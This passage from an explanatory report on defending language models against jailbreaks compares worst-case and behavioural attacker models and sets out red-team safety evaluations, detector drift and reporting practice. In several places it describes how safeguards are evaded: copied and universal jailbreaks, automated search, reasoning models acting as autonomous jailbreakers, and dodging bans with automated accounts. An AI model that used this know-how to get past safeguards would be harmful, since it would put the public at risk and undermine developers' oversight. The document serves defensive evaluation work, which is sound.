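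A 31-fold difference in harm is plausible if one successful jailbreak produces an offensive joke and another helps someone build a weapon. In that case, a supporter of worst-case planning could fairly argue that the average jailbreaker hardly matters. A defence based only on the number of attempts may protect the system mainly against hobbyists.

Intending serious harm doesn't by itself lead someone to find the best attack against a defence. Some government-backed hackers, for example, pasted in public jailbreaks. If the people who intend the most harm also copy, a defence based on how attackers behave will stop more of them than one that assumes they are fully rational. The developer therefore needs evidence about how the most dangerous users search, but companies have less of this evidence than any other kind.

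A developer can avoid some of this conflict by planning separately for different harms. Classifiers for biological weapons can follow the worst-case plan, while those for insults and spam follow a plan based on how real attackers behave. This requires safeguards that can distinguish the two kinds of request and don't compete for the same budget.

### Counter-terrorism funding

The US government faced a similar allocation problem in 2004, when it divided $675 million among 47 urban areas to protect them from terrorism. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, used this budget to compare two ways of planning. In their model, a strategic attacker sees the defences and strikes where expected damage is greatest, while a non-strategic attacker ignores the defences and, in the main analysis, picks at random from a list of the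 most valuable areas.

The plan for a strategic attacker led to lower expected losses unless the attacker was at least 73% likely to be non-strategic. This threshold fell as low as 58% for budgets between zero and $2 billion. It could drop below 50% in extreme cases.

The invented example gives a similar result. Covering only copied prompts is the best plan against attackers who never change their habits, but across all attackers it beats the worst-case plan only if those who never change account for more than 56% of harm-weighted attempts. A developer who can't be confident of that should prefer the worst-case plan to one that ignores adaptation.

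This result doesn't settle the dispute over behavioural planning, because Shan and Zhuang did not test a plan based on predictions of how imperfect attackers will react. Their main analysis also favours worst-case planning because its non-strategic attackers prefer the most valuable areas, which the plan for a strategic attacker defends anyway. In the jailbreak example, by contrast, most attackers use copied prompts, the family that the worst-case plan covers least.

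Zhang, Wang and Zhuang (2021) did include such a plan in *Modeling Multi-target Defender-attacker Games with Quantal Response Attack Strategies*. They used data from the same funding programme and a database of terrorist attacks to estimate how rational attackers are. They then compared four cases, in which the attacker was either fully rational or followed quantal response, and the defender was either right or wrong about which.

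Of the four cases, the defender lost the most when it expected quantal response but faced a fully rational attacker. The opposite mistake led to a higher loss than correctly expecting quantal response, but about the same loss as correctly expecting a rational attacker. The invented example has the same asymmetry. Preparing for best responders when there are none raises the loss from 0.42 to 0.51, while failing to prepare for them when they do attack raises it from 0.51 to 0.80.

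Zhang and colleagues also found that the quantal response plan was closer to the government's real allocation than the fully rational plan was. This is weak evidence that planning for imperfect attackers is better, though it might suggest that officials already do it. Critics had long complained that money went to low-risk places for political reasons. In Shan and Zhuang's data, New York accounts for 52% of expected property losses but received 7% of the 2004 funding, while Fresno, with expected losses of about $200,000, received $7.1 million. In one of their examples, the attacker is 80% likely to be strategic, and the best plan gives New York $298 million and leaves 41 of the 47 areas with nothing. Any plan that spreads money more widely than this will look closer to the real budget, whatever the reasons for that budget.

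### False refusals

Safeguards that stop more attacks also tend to refuse more harmless requests. The example assumes that this increase in refusals is the same for every family of attacks. It probably varies, because a filter can recognise a famous prompt by its wording, while a hand-made dialogue may look like an ordinary conversation.

Suppose the developer's budget is a limit on false refusals, and covering hand-made dialogue causes twice as many as covering either of the other attacks. The worst-case plan becomes 0.03, 0.27 and 0.42, and its loss rises from 0.51 to 0.58. A behavioural plan of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 loses 0.48 on average. Both plans move away from hand-made dialogue, and the gap between them hardly changes. It is therefore worth measuring how many false refusals each safeguard causes, but accounting for them doesn't automatically favour either plan.

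Behavioural planning can be the better choice when the attacks in question are very rare. If a safeguard turns away many scientists to stop a method that almost nobody uses, it certainly hinders their work and may prevent very little misuse. A worst-case planner can answer that the method is rare partly because the safeguard exists. Removing a safeguard because few people attack it can therefore be a mistake. In the example, automated search has a 2% share under the worst-case plan, 8% with no defence and 21% when only copied prompts are covered.

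Comparisons also need a realistic limit on false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors with false alarms limited to 5% and 1% of harmless requests, and treats the 1% limit as closer to real deployment. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms and the 1% limit 10,000. If 1,000 jailbreak attempts arrived that day and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 51 would be correct under the 5% limit and one in 11 under the 1% limit.

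*Beyond AUROC* deliberately assumes an attacker who submits published prompts and doesn't adapt to the detector, so it is a fair test of whether a safeguard handles common attacks with acceptable trade-offs. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to satisfy either people who model real jailbreakers or people who model fully rational attackers. An attacker who searches for prompts the detector misses may still defeat one that passes.

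### Planning when the attacker model may be wrong

A behavioural plan depends on estimates that can go out of date. If someone released a tool that cut the effort of automated search from 2 to 0.5, about two thirds of attackers would use automated search against the behavioural plan, and its average loss would rise from 0.42 to 0.66. The worst-case plan's loss would stay at 0.51. The two plans' losses would already be equal if the effort fell to about 1.26.

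If the developer refitted the model and changed the coverage to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the loss would fall to 0.49, but the advantage over the worst-case plan would shrink from 0.09 to less than 0.03. As strong attacks become easier, studying people's reluctance to use them helps less. Allodi and colleagues' model has the same property because it treats the all-powerful attacker as the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

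A developer can watch for such a change by measuring effort repeatedly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI estimates effort in dollars. The estimate starts from the price of a test query and depends on how many candidate jailbreaks work, how much the successful ones differ from each other, and how cleverly the attacker tests them. A smart attacker drops poor candidates after a small trial, while a blind one gives every candidate the full test. A developer would have to add to this query-based estimate the attacker's own time, which Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from earlier research.

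Attackers might also mislead the developer on purpose. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) considers a defender who fits one quantal response model to everyone's past attacks. A fully rational attacker among them acts misleadingly while the defender collects data, then exploits the resulting plan. A jailbreaker could try this by flooding a service with copied prompts before using automated search, though each fake attempt would risk a ban.

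Butler and colleagues work out the range of true behaviour that could have produced a deceptive attacker's manipulated data, then choose the plan with the best worst case within that range. In their experiments, this helped the defender and hurt the deceptive attacker. With this method, a defender can use behavioural evidence without trusting a single estimate.

Supporters of behavioural planning can reasonably reply that a plan can still work when the attacker model is fairly inaccurate. Rahman and colleagues tested one quantal response plan, without retuning it, against 18 simulated attackers in their network game. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, including two that stopped at the first acceptable option. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against attackers that almost always played a best response.

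Those losses are small in a game where the standard plan's payoff was −77.55, but the gains were also small, at most 1.08 even when ties went against the standard plan. In the invented example, a best responder raises the loss by 0.29, which is more than half of what the worst-case plan loses. Whether the gains from behavioural planning justify the possible losses depends on the particular safeguards, so the developer has to calculate both.

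Developers who don't know which attackers to expect can also use a compromise from *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026). The paper considers a defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget, and warns that preparing only for the worst case can be overly cautious. It suggests minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is how much more a plan loses than the best plan would have lost if the defender had known the budget.

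In the example, coverage of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.44 roughly achieves this. It loses 0.47 on average to the imperfect attackers and 0.56 to a best responder. Against either type, it loses at most about 0.05 more than the plan designed for that type. It does best of the plans considered here when best responders account for between about 17% and 45% of harm-weighted attempts, so a developer who knows only that the share is in that range has no reason to choose a plan designed for one type of attacker.

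## Designing a safety evaluation around realistic attackers

To estimate the harm a particular system could cause, an evaluator has to use evidence about how people search for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues describe a detailed procedure for this. In their example, a hypothetical developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper contains no red-team results, so it can't show that the procedure's estimates would be accurate.

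### Choosing the attacker and the requests

The developer first has to decide whose behaviour to estimate. In the example, experts look at tests of the model's abilities and conclude that it could add serious risk only by helping novices along a particular route to large-scale harm. If government groups could also do much more damage with the model, the developer would need a separate evaluation for them.

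The two-week minimum for a misuse attempt excludes almost all hobbyist jailbreakers. That makes sense for a harm that takes months of work, but not for a harm someone could cause with one or two answers. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make in such cases.

Evaluators often do not specify the attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a simple remedy, in which the red team records the person it is emulating as well as the system it is testing.

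Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. This is difficult when there are many routes to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If people can't jailbreak the model for those tasks, they probably can't for the rest.

The choice of test requests can change the result a lot. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards were uneven even within a single category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. An evaluator who picked only well-guarded requests would greatly overestimate the protection.

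### Recording the time people spend on evasion

Each red-team member then tries to get the requests answered. They may reword a request, split it up, or combine pieces from several conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unprotected model's answer. These scores and the hours the member spent go into that member's safeguard evasion cost curve.

Grading is hard because a real novice often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The most realistic test hides the correct answers and penalises wrong submissions, since a novice who acted on bad information would lose time. Clymer and colleagues choose a more cautious version, in which members don't know the correct answers but can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. The most cautious test gives members the correct answers in advance, so they can see where the model is going wrong.

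Red-team members can also attempt the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. This freedom makes the system look easier to break than it would be in practice. The developer can reduce this bias by sorting the requests into stages and scoring each member on their weakest stage.

Novices and red-team members also differ in how much they can do before the developer's daily retraining on new jailbreaks. A novice might use only three answers in a day, but a red-team member with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list. In the evaluation, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first.

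The developer needs to evaluate bans separately because red-team members who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation, the developer tells members when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their record, but lets them keep their accounts. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that a red team can't use.

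### From evasion time to added risk

To turn these curves into an estimate of harm, the developer needs to know how long people are willing to try. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The added risk is

*aD* × the average of [*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) − *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*)]

Here *p*ₚₒₛₜ applies when the safeguarded assistant is available and *p*ₙₒₙₑ when there is no assistant. The average is over the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time different people would invest. (One formula in the paper uses the curve for an unprotected assistant where *p*ₙₒₙₑ belongs. Taken literally, it would make any safeguarded assistant appear to reduce risk.)

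Experts estimate *p*ₙₒₙₑ directly. For *p*ₚₒₛₜ, they start with *p*ₚᵣₑ, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and add the time lost to safeguards. If a novice makes *Q* requests per week and needs *E*(*r*) weeks to evade safeguards for *r* requests, then

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker gets as far as someone with an unprotected assistant would, but takes longer.

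In an invented case, a red-team member takes three weeks to find a reusable jailbreak. The system would have banned four accounts in that time, and replacing each takes half a week, so the jailbreak takes five weeks in all. After that, every ten requests take another half week of evasion. A novice makes ten requests in a week of ordinary work. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.5 points with an unprotected assistant.

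Experts expect 100 attempts a year from three groups of people.

| People per year | Time they will spend | Success without assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 weeks | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 8 weeks | 0.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 26 weeks | 2.6% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.68 | 3.40 | 1.18 |

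Someone with eight weeks spends five of them finding the jailbreak, two working, and one on further evasion. Their chance of success is therefore 1%, the same as after two weeks with an unprotected assistant. Someone with 26 weeks gets 14 weeks of work done.

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 2.72 successes per year to 0.50. If each success does $10 million of damage, the remaining risk is $5 million a year, so the system would pass with a threshold of $6 million. The ten most persistent people account for 88% of the remaining risk.

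People with only three weeks can't find the jailbreak in time, so the formula taken literally gives them no chance of success. The table instead assumes that they work without the assistant. If they spent all three weeks on failed jailbreaks, the added risk would fall to 0.32 successes, because they would have lost the time to try other methods that might have worked.

The result depends heavily on the bans. Without them the jailbreak would take three weeks, and the added risk would be about $7.7 million, which is over the threshold. Google has seen hackers use software that registers accounts automatically. If novices can get that software, replacing an account might take minutes instead of half a week.

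Real red teams produce many curves, and averaging them too early hides risk. Suppose half of attackers need one week to find the jailbreak and half need nine. The average is still five weeks, but the added risk rises from 0.50 to 0.78 successes because the quick half gain more than the slow half lose. The slow attackers' loss is limited because they can always work without the assistant. If the quick attackers were also the most persistent, the added risk would be 1.07 successes. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the risk for each curve before averaging, and should check whether skill and persistence are correlated.

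### Where the calculation departs from real behaviour

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They say that some are false but think a developer can make all six err on the side of caution. Three of the six conflict with how people jailbreak.

The risk estimates assume that attempts are independent, but one person's jailbreak can spread to everyone. If nobody in the hypothetical case had to search for a jailbreak, the added risk would rise to about $16 million a year.

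They also assume a fixed number of attempts. Some people might make an attempt only because a capable assistant is available, and strong safeguards might deter some of them. The developer can allow for this by using a larger *a* for the world with the assistant than for the world without it, but the experts would have little evidence on how much larger it should be.

Finally, they assume that novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected assistant but take longer. Many real users stop asking after a few refusals. Someone may be willing to spend eight weeks on a project but only one on fighting the safeguards. If the middle group in the invented case gave up on the assistant after a week and worked without it for the other seven, the added risk would fall only from 0.50 to 0.41 successes, because the persistent group accounts for most of the risk. An evaluator can be quite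 wrong about how the typical person behaves and still get a reasonable answer, provided they are right about the persistent group.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They still prefer it to having no model, but warn that adding caution at every step could cause false alarms and needless work for developers. An evaluator can at least vary each input to see which ones change the decision. In the invented case, the time needed to replace a banned account is one of them.

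### Whether red teams are better than the people they represent

The argument depends on red-team members being more competent, on average, than the novices they represent. If they are, novices would need more evasion time than the red team's curves show, so the estimated risk is probably too high.

Some evidence supports the premise. Experts outperformed novices in Yu and colleagues' fake-news experiment, and some government hackers merely pasted in public prompts. The AI Security Institute needed over seven hours of expert work to develop a new universal jailbreak for one system. It expects that a novice would take far longer, but it did not measure this.

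The premise could still fail. A red-team member with a 40-hour contract may start out more skilled than a novice, but a novice who keeps trying for six months will learn a lot about jailbreaking, and the most persistent people pose most of the risk. Some novices also use stolen keys, which the red team can't, or buy access from a service like Kriminal. And novices can be more inventive than experts, as they were in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

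If real attackers took half as long as the red team at every stage of the invented case, the added risk would be $11 million instead of $5 million. The developer would release a system that should have failed the test, and would also lose its warning time, because the plan relies on the red team finding serious jailbreaks before novices do.

Even if the premise is true, it is only about individuals. A thousand novices can find something that ten experts miss, just as crowds in competitions broke scenarios that most individual players could not. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. Their red team therefore benefits from other people's discoveries, but only after someone shares or sells them.

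A developer could test the premise by giving real novices the same task, with harmless stand-in requests where necessary, and comparing the two sets of curves. If the novices came close to the red team, the developer should recruit better red-team members or add a safety margin. If the red team did far better, the evaluation might be holding back a system that is safe enough.

### Recruitment and pay

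Clymer and colleagues want the developer to recruit two groups of red-team members. The first group is contractors hired for their record of evading safeguards, who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk. The second is members of the public, who take part through a bounty that pays only for fulfilled requests. Neither group should own shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a launch and might not try their hardest to prevent one.

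They would also dismiss contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. This raises the average skill, which makes the estimate more cautious, but it also narrows the spread of results. An evaluator who wants to know how much attackers differ should keep the dismissed contractors' data.

Recruiters also need to look beyond the people who already work on red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or used collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science.

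Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. They judged it mainly by attack success rate and by how much of the space they had covered. One disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. A criminal who already had a working prompt wouldn't care about contributing to the technology or covering the space.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. Real jailbreakers often read the reply and try again, so single-message tests miss much of what they do. The interviews may not describe commercial red teams well, because the researchers recruited people through public datasets and most of the industry practitioners they invited did not take part. But other evaluators reuse these datasets and the assumptions built into them.

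### What the instructions change

Two red teams with the same skills and budget may get different results if the organisers give them different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differed in 13 ways. Some only told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a narrow risk and listed detailed rules. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

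The researchers then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote them for three types of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks from each. They sent every attack to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
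|---|---|
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| Does not define the harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

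The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Both features came with the original five sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could explain the results. Together, the factors in the researchers' statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in success. The attackers were AI models, and people may react differently to the same wording.

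The finding about how detailed the attacker's instructions are is more useful for planning an evaluation. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but about 5% when they named a more specific harm. Broad instructions let the attacker look for a weak spot anywhere, but most malicious users seem to have a fixed goal, which specific instructions represent better. Evaluators should use broad instructions to test whether anyone can get harmful help of any kind, and name the specific harm when they are estimating a particular risk.

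Feffer and colleagues argue that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it. This is right for comparisons between reports, but may be slightly too strong when every system was tested under the same instructions. If publishing the full instructions would help attackers, they suggest that the organiser instead publish a description covering the 13 features.

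### What to report

The most useful result is a list of how long each red-team member took to first break the system. Suppose eight people each have 40 hours. Four succeed, after 3, 9, 14 and 31 hours, and the other four don't. The evaluator should publish all eight results, listing the last four as "more than 40 hours". The four successes took about 14 hours on average, but half the team needed more than 40, so a summary should include both figures.

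The list also shows the spread, which the risk calculation needs. The person who took three hours may have been lucky or may represent a small group of very able attackers. The evaluator can investigate by giving that person a second system or a new set of requests.

A small team's failure to break a system proves little. If none of ten people breaks it in 40 hours, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10), the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 30 people and no successes, the limit falls to about 10%.

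The worst-case result should come from a separate test in which the attackers know how the safeguards work and have plenty of computing power. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A novice would be unlikely to invent such a technique, so including it in the average for novices would make that average meaningless. But leaving it out of the report would hide that someone can break the system, and a published tool could later let novices use the same attack.

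A safety evaluation should report each figure with the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, available time and access to the system, along with what counted as success. For instance, the 40-fold difference that the AI Security Institute reported is between attacks that took its own experts ten minutes and over seven hours. Both involved biological misuse requests, and the ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness. The institute adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

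### The UK principles and current practice

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards working.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outside organisations.
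4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

Clymer and colleagues follow these steps and add the risk calculation. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the institute, so the close match between the two documents is not independent support for either. The principles are more flexible, since a developer could follow all five steps without estimating how long anyone would keep trying, and could use fixed sets of prompts as part of the evidence. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute presents the safety case as one of several ways to connect test results with a release decision.

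OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a leading developer now publishes about the attackers and harms it considers. A system card is a report released with a model that describes its abilities and safety tests. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI considers attackers including lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. For cyber attacks, it considers both small and well-resourced operations. It also describes the harms it fears, rather than only promising to prevent misuse.

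Some of OpenAI's tests simulate attackers instead of scoring single prompts. In one, automated attackers hold long conversations with the model and adjust to its replies. OpenAI reports how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, for different values of *n*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but the results over *n* attempts are much closer to what a persistent attacker experiences.

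However, OpenAI ran the long-conversation test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service, so the result covers only one of the several safeguards an attacker would have to get past. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teams should prioritize testing the whole system against realistic threats.

OpenAI did test the whole system in other exercises, where its own red team could often see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips just to run the model under attack. This was close to a worst-case test. It uncovered new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

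Four private firms also attacked the protected system and could see which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. If each firm had a 50% chance of finding one, and their results were independent, all four would fail one time in 16. The result is reasonable evidence that such jailbreaks are not easy for professionals to find, but it doesn't show that they are very rare.

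The account of these exercises includes computing hours and the number of firms, but not how long each attacker took to achieve a first break. It also doesn't match each test to one of the attackers OpenAI named earlier. A reader can tell that strong attackers tried hard, but can't estimate how long a novice would need or how many novices would give up before succeeding. The card summarises a longer internal report, which keeps anything that might help attackers out of public view. OpenAI could probably publish the hours per attacker, since they seem unlikely to reveal much.

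OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. A red-team member with an ordinary account may therefore face weaker safeguards than a suspicious user would, and one whose account OpenAI has flagged may face stronger safeguards than a careful criminal would. The evaluator should report which kind of account each red-team member used.

### Common errors

An outside reader can find signs of many mistakes in these evaluations if the organiser publishes results for each person and each request.

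| Error | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The exercise ended too soon | Members were still finding new jailbreaks on the last day |
| Members weren't trying hard | Many logged only a few hours, or stopped as soon as they had earned their flat fee |
| The average leaves out people who failed | The average time to break is short, although most members never broke the system |
| One discovery counts as many | Most of the successful prompts are nearly identical |
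| Members chose only the easy requests | Successes fall on the same few requests for everyone |
| Members already knew the answers | Scores rise on repeated questions but not on new ones |
| The developer trained against this red team's habits | Existing members do worse than before, but new recruits do as well as the first members did |
| The evaluator counted bans twice | Members lost real time to blocked accounts and also received a time penalty |
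| The grader accepted poor answers | Experts reject many answers that the grader passed |
| The red team was weaker than real attackers | Soon after release, outsiders break the system faster than any member did |

Some of these signs can have other causes. Successes may cluster on a few requests because the safeguards are weak only there, and outsiders may break a system quickly because thousands tried at once. The evaluator can usually identify the cause with a small follow-up test, such as assigning the neglected requests to the team's most successful members.

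## Deciding when an attacker model is out of date

An attacker model fitted in March can go out of date even if it accurately described how people were searching then. Someone may publish a jailbreak that others can use without searching for their own, the prompts in circulation may change, or new tools may make searching easier. These changes call for different responses, so a developer needs to know which has happened.

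### When one discovery spreads

Most attacker models treat each person as an independent searcher. Once a skilled person publishes a jailbreak, the people who copy it look like much better searchers than they are.

A standard model of how rumours spread gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose 1,000 people want a jailbreak and one of them has it. The number who have it doubles each week at first, then grows more slowly as fewer people are left to reach. After *t* weeks, the share who have it is

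*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 999 × 2^−*t*)

The table shows how much people could use the jailbreak before a patch, measured in person-weeks. One person-week is one person with access for one week.

| Developer patches after | Share who have the jailbreak by then | Person-weeks of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 5 weeks | 3% | 44 |
| 10 weeks | 51% | about 1,000 |

Taking ten weeks to patch instead of five gives people about 23 times as much access. Real jailbreaks can spread much faster, since a popular account can reach thousands of people in a day. They can also spread much more slowly, as when Discord users kept their prompts off public sites for months.

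An average search time would not show this kind of change, so an evaluator should estimate the share of people who already have a jailbreak separately from how long the others take to find one.

### A universal jailbreak released during a deployment

Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak appearing after a model's release. Novices begin misuse attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment someone publishes the jailbreak and the safeguards stop working completely. Over many runs, the annual rate of harm levels off before the jailbreak appears, then climbs to a higher level.

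With the paper's example settings, the rate takes three months to pass the risk threshold. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it has time to spare.

The rate climbs slowly because attackers with a jailbreak still have to do the rest of the work themselves. For each person who is partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears, the program finds the point at which someone with an unprotected assistant would have had the same chance of success, and continues from there.

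In the invented case from the previous section, someone 11 weeks into a 26-week attempt has a 2% chance of success, the same as after four weeks with an unprotected assistant. If the jailbreak appears at that moment, the remaining 15 weeks bring them to the equivalent of 19 unprotected weeks. Their final chance of success is 9.5% instead of 7%. (The published outline of the program appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk.)

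The simulation assumes that the broken system behaves like an unprotected one. This is cautious, because account bans might still slow people down. It also assumes that a person's further progress depends only on how far they have got and which assistant they are using. The most doubtful assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A famous jailbreak could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

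The three-month figure also comes from a single invented case, with a remaining risk of $5 million a year and a threshold of $6 million. Under the simulation's assumptions, a universal jailbreak would push the annual rate past that threshold within three days. The 60 people a year who will spend only three weeks trying had been getting nothing from the assistant, and they would start getting useful answers at once.

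If the developer fixed the problem after four weeks, the extra successes in that time would cause only about $0.5 million of harm. A developer should therefore state whether its threshold applies to the current rate or to the yearly total, because the same incident can exceed one limit and not the other.

The jailbreak would also change which attackers matter most. Before it appeared, the ten most persistent people accounted for 88% of the added risk. If everyone had it from the start of their attempt, those ten would account for 38%. An attacker model focused on the most persistent people would have been reasonable before the jailbreak appeared but badly wrong soon afterwards.

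A month is too long for harms that take only days. For slower harms, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release.

### When the prompts in circulation change

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from a hand-relabelled version of Shen and colleagues' collection.

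The other 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website that listed prompts in order of net votes, meaning votes in favour minus votes against. Archived copies of the site show how many votes each prompt had, but not how often anyone used it. The researchers therefore had to assume how people choose. If prompt *i* has *v*ᵢ net votes and is currently gaining *g*ᵢ votes a day, then

chance that a novice picks prompt *i* = *v*ᵢ / Σₖ *v*ₖ

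chance that an experienced user picks prompt *i* = *g*ᵢ / Σₖ *g*ₖ

Negative values count as zero. The researchers reasoned that novices want anything that works and mostly come across well-known prompts, while experienced users follow whatever is attracting attention. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from either type of user.

Suppose one prompt has 900 votes and gains 5 a day, while a newer one has 100 votes and gains 20 a day. Novices pick the older prompt 90% of the time, and experienced users pick it 20% of the time. If both groups make the same number of picks, the older prompt gets 55% of them.

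This rule is an assumption used to build the data, so the dataset provides no evidence that half of jailbreakers are novices or that experienced ones follow trends. The assumption also affects how much change the study could find, because the mix of prompts would have changed more slowly if experienced users had kept using their old favourites.

All 3,000 samples in the dataset come from 76 prompts, each combined with many different harmful requests, so a detector receives the same wording repeatedly. The researchers also dated each prompt to the day its votes peaked and ignored earlier votes. The dataset therefore leaves out the early spread of each jailbreak, when a patch would do the most good.

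The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. On a service with 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, missed attempts would rise from 2 a day to 55.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts. Each week, the current version labelled the new requests, and the researchers added those labels to the training data for the next version. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless requests, this cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

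Self-training works only if each version of the detector can recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. The prompts in this dataset changed slowly enough for that, but the method still needed a good initial detector and plenty of data. When the researchers labelled only the first week correctly and retrained every two months, the detector did no better than one they never retrained. To save money, they also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but this did slightly worse than not retraining.

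The study covers single messages that people wrote by hand, and it assumes nobody adapts to the detector. On two types of automated attack that were missing from the training data, the weekly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A second method takes a suspicious prompt that has already produced a harmful answer and tests whether the same prompt also unlocks other kinds of harmful request. It caught 51% and 79%. It makes more mistakes on ordinary jailbreaks, but it doesn't depend on recognising the wording.

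A detector can go out of date while the attacker model is still accurate. If people choose prompts by popularity, the same rule applied to this month's votes will predict this month's choices, even if every prompt is new. The developer then needs to update the list of prompts but can keep the fitted weights. The developer needs to refit the weights when the rule stops predicting what people choose from the updated list.

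### When searching takes less skill

Research suggests that software can now do some of the searching that once took skill. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found that off-the-shelf reasoning models could try to jailbreak other models without human supervision, fully succeeding on 3% to 90% of test requests, depending on the target. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) found that a simple selection algorithm could learn which of 70 known jailbreaks suited a particular model. However, they tested mainly open-weight models, and the success rate was only 21% in a small trial on a commercial one.

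These tools take over the parts of the search that people do badly, such as keeping records, picking a working prompt from hundreds, and sticking with tedious work. An attacker model fitted to people's forgetfulness and impatience may therefore fail once attackers hand this work to software, as some of the malicious users in Google's reports have begun to do.

Automated attackers aren't necessarily fully rational. Of the four reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, two usually stopped asking after one success, while another kept pressing for more detail. An evaluator can study such habits and fit a separate model to automated attempts. Results also varied widely, so as search gets easier, the attacker model for a poorly guarded system may become outdated long before the one for a well-guarded system.

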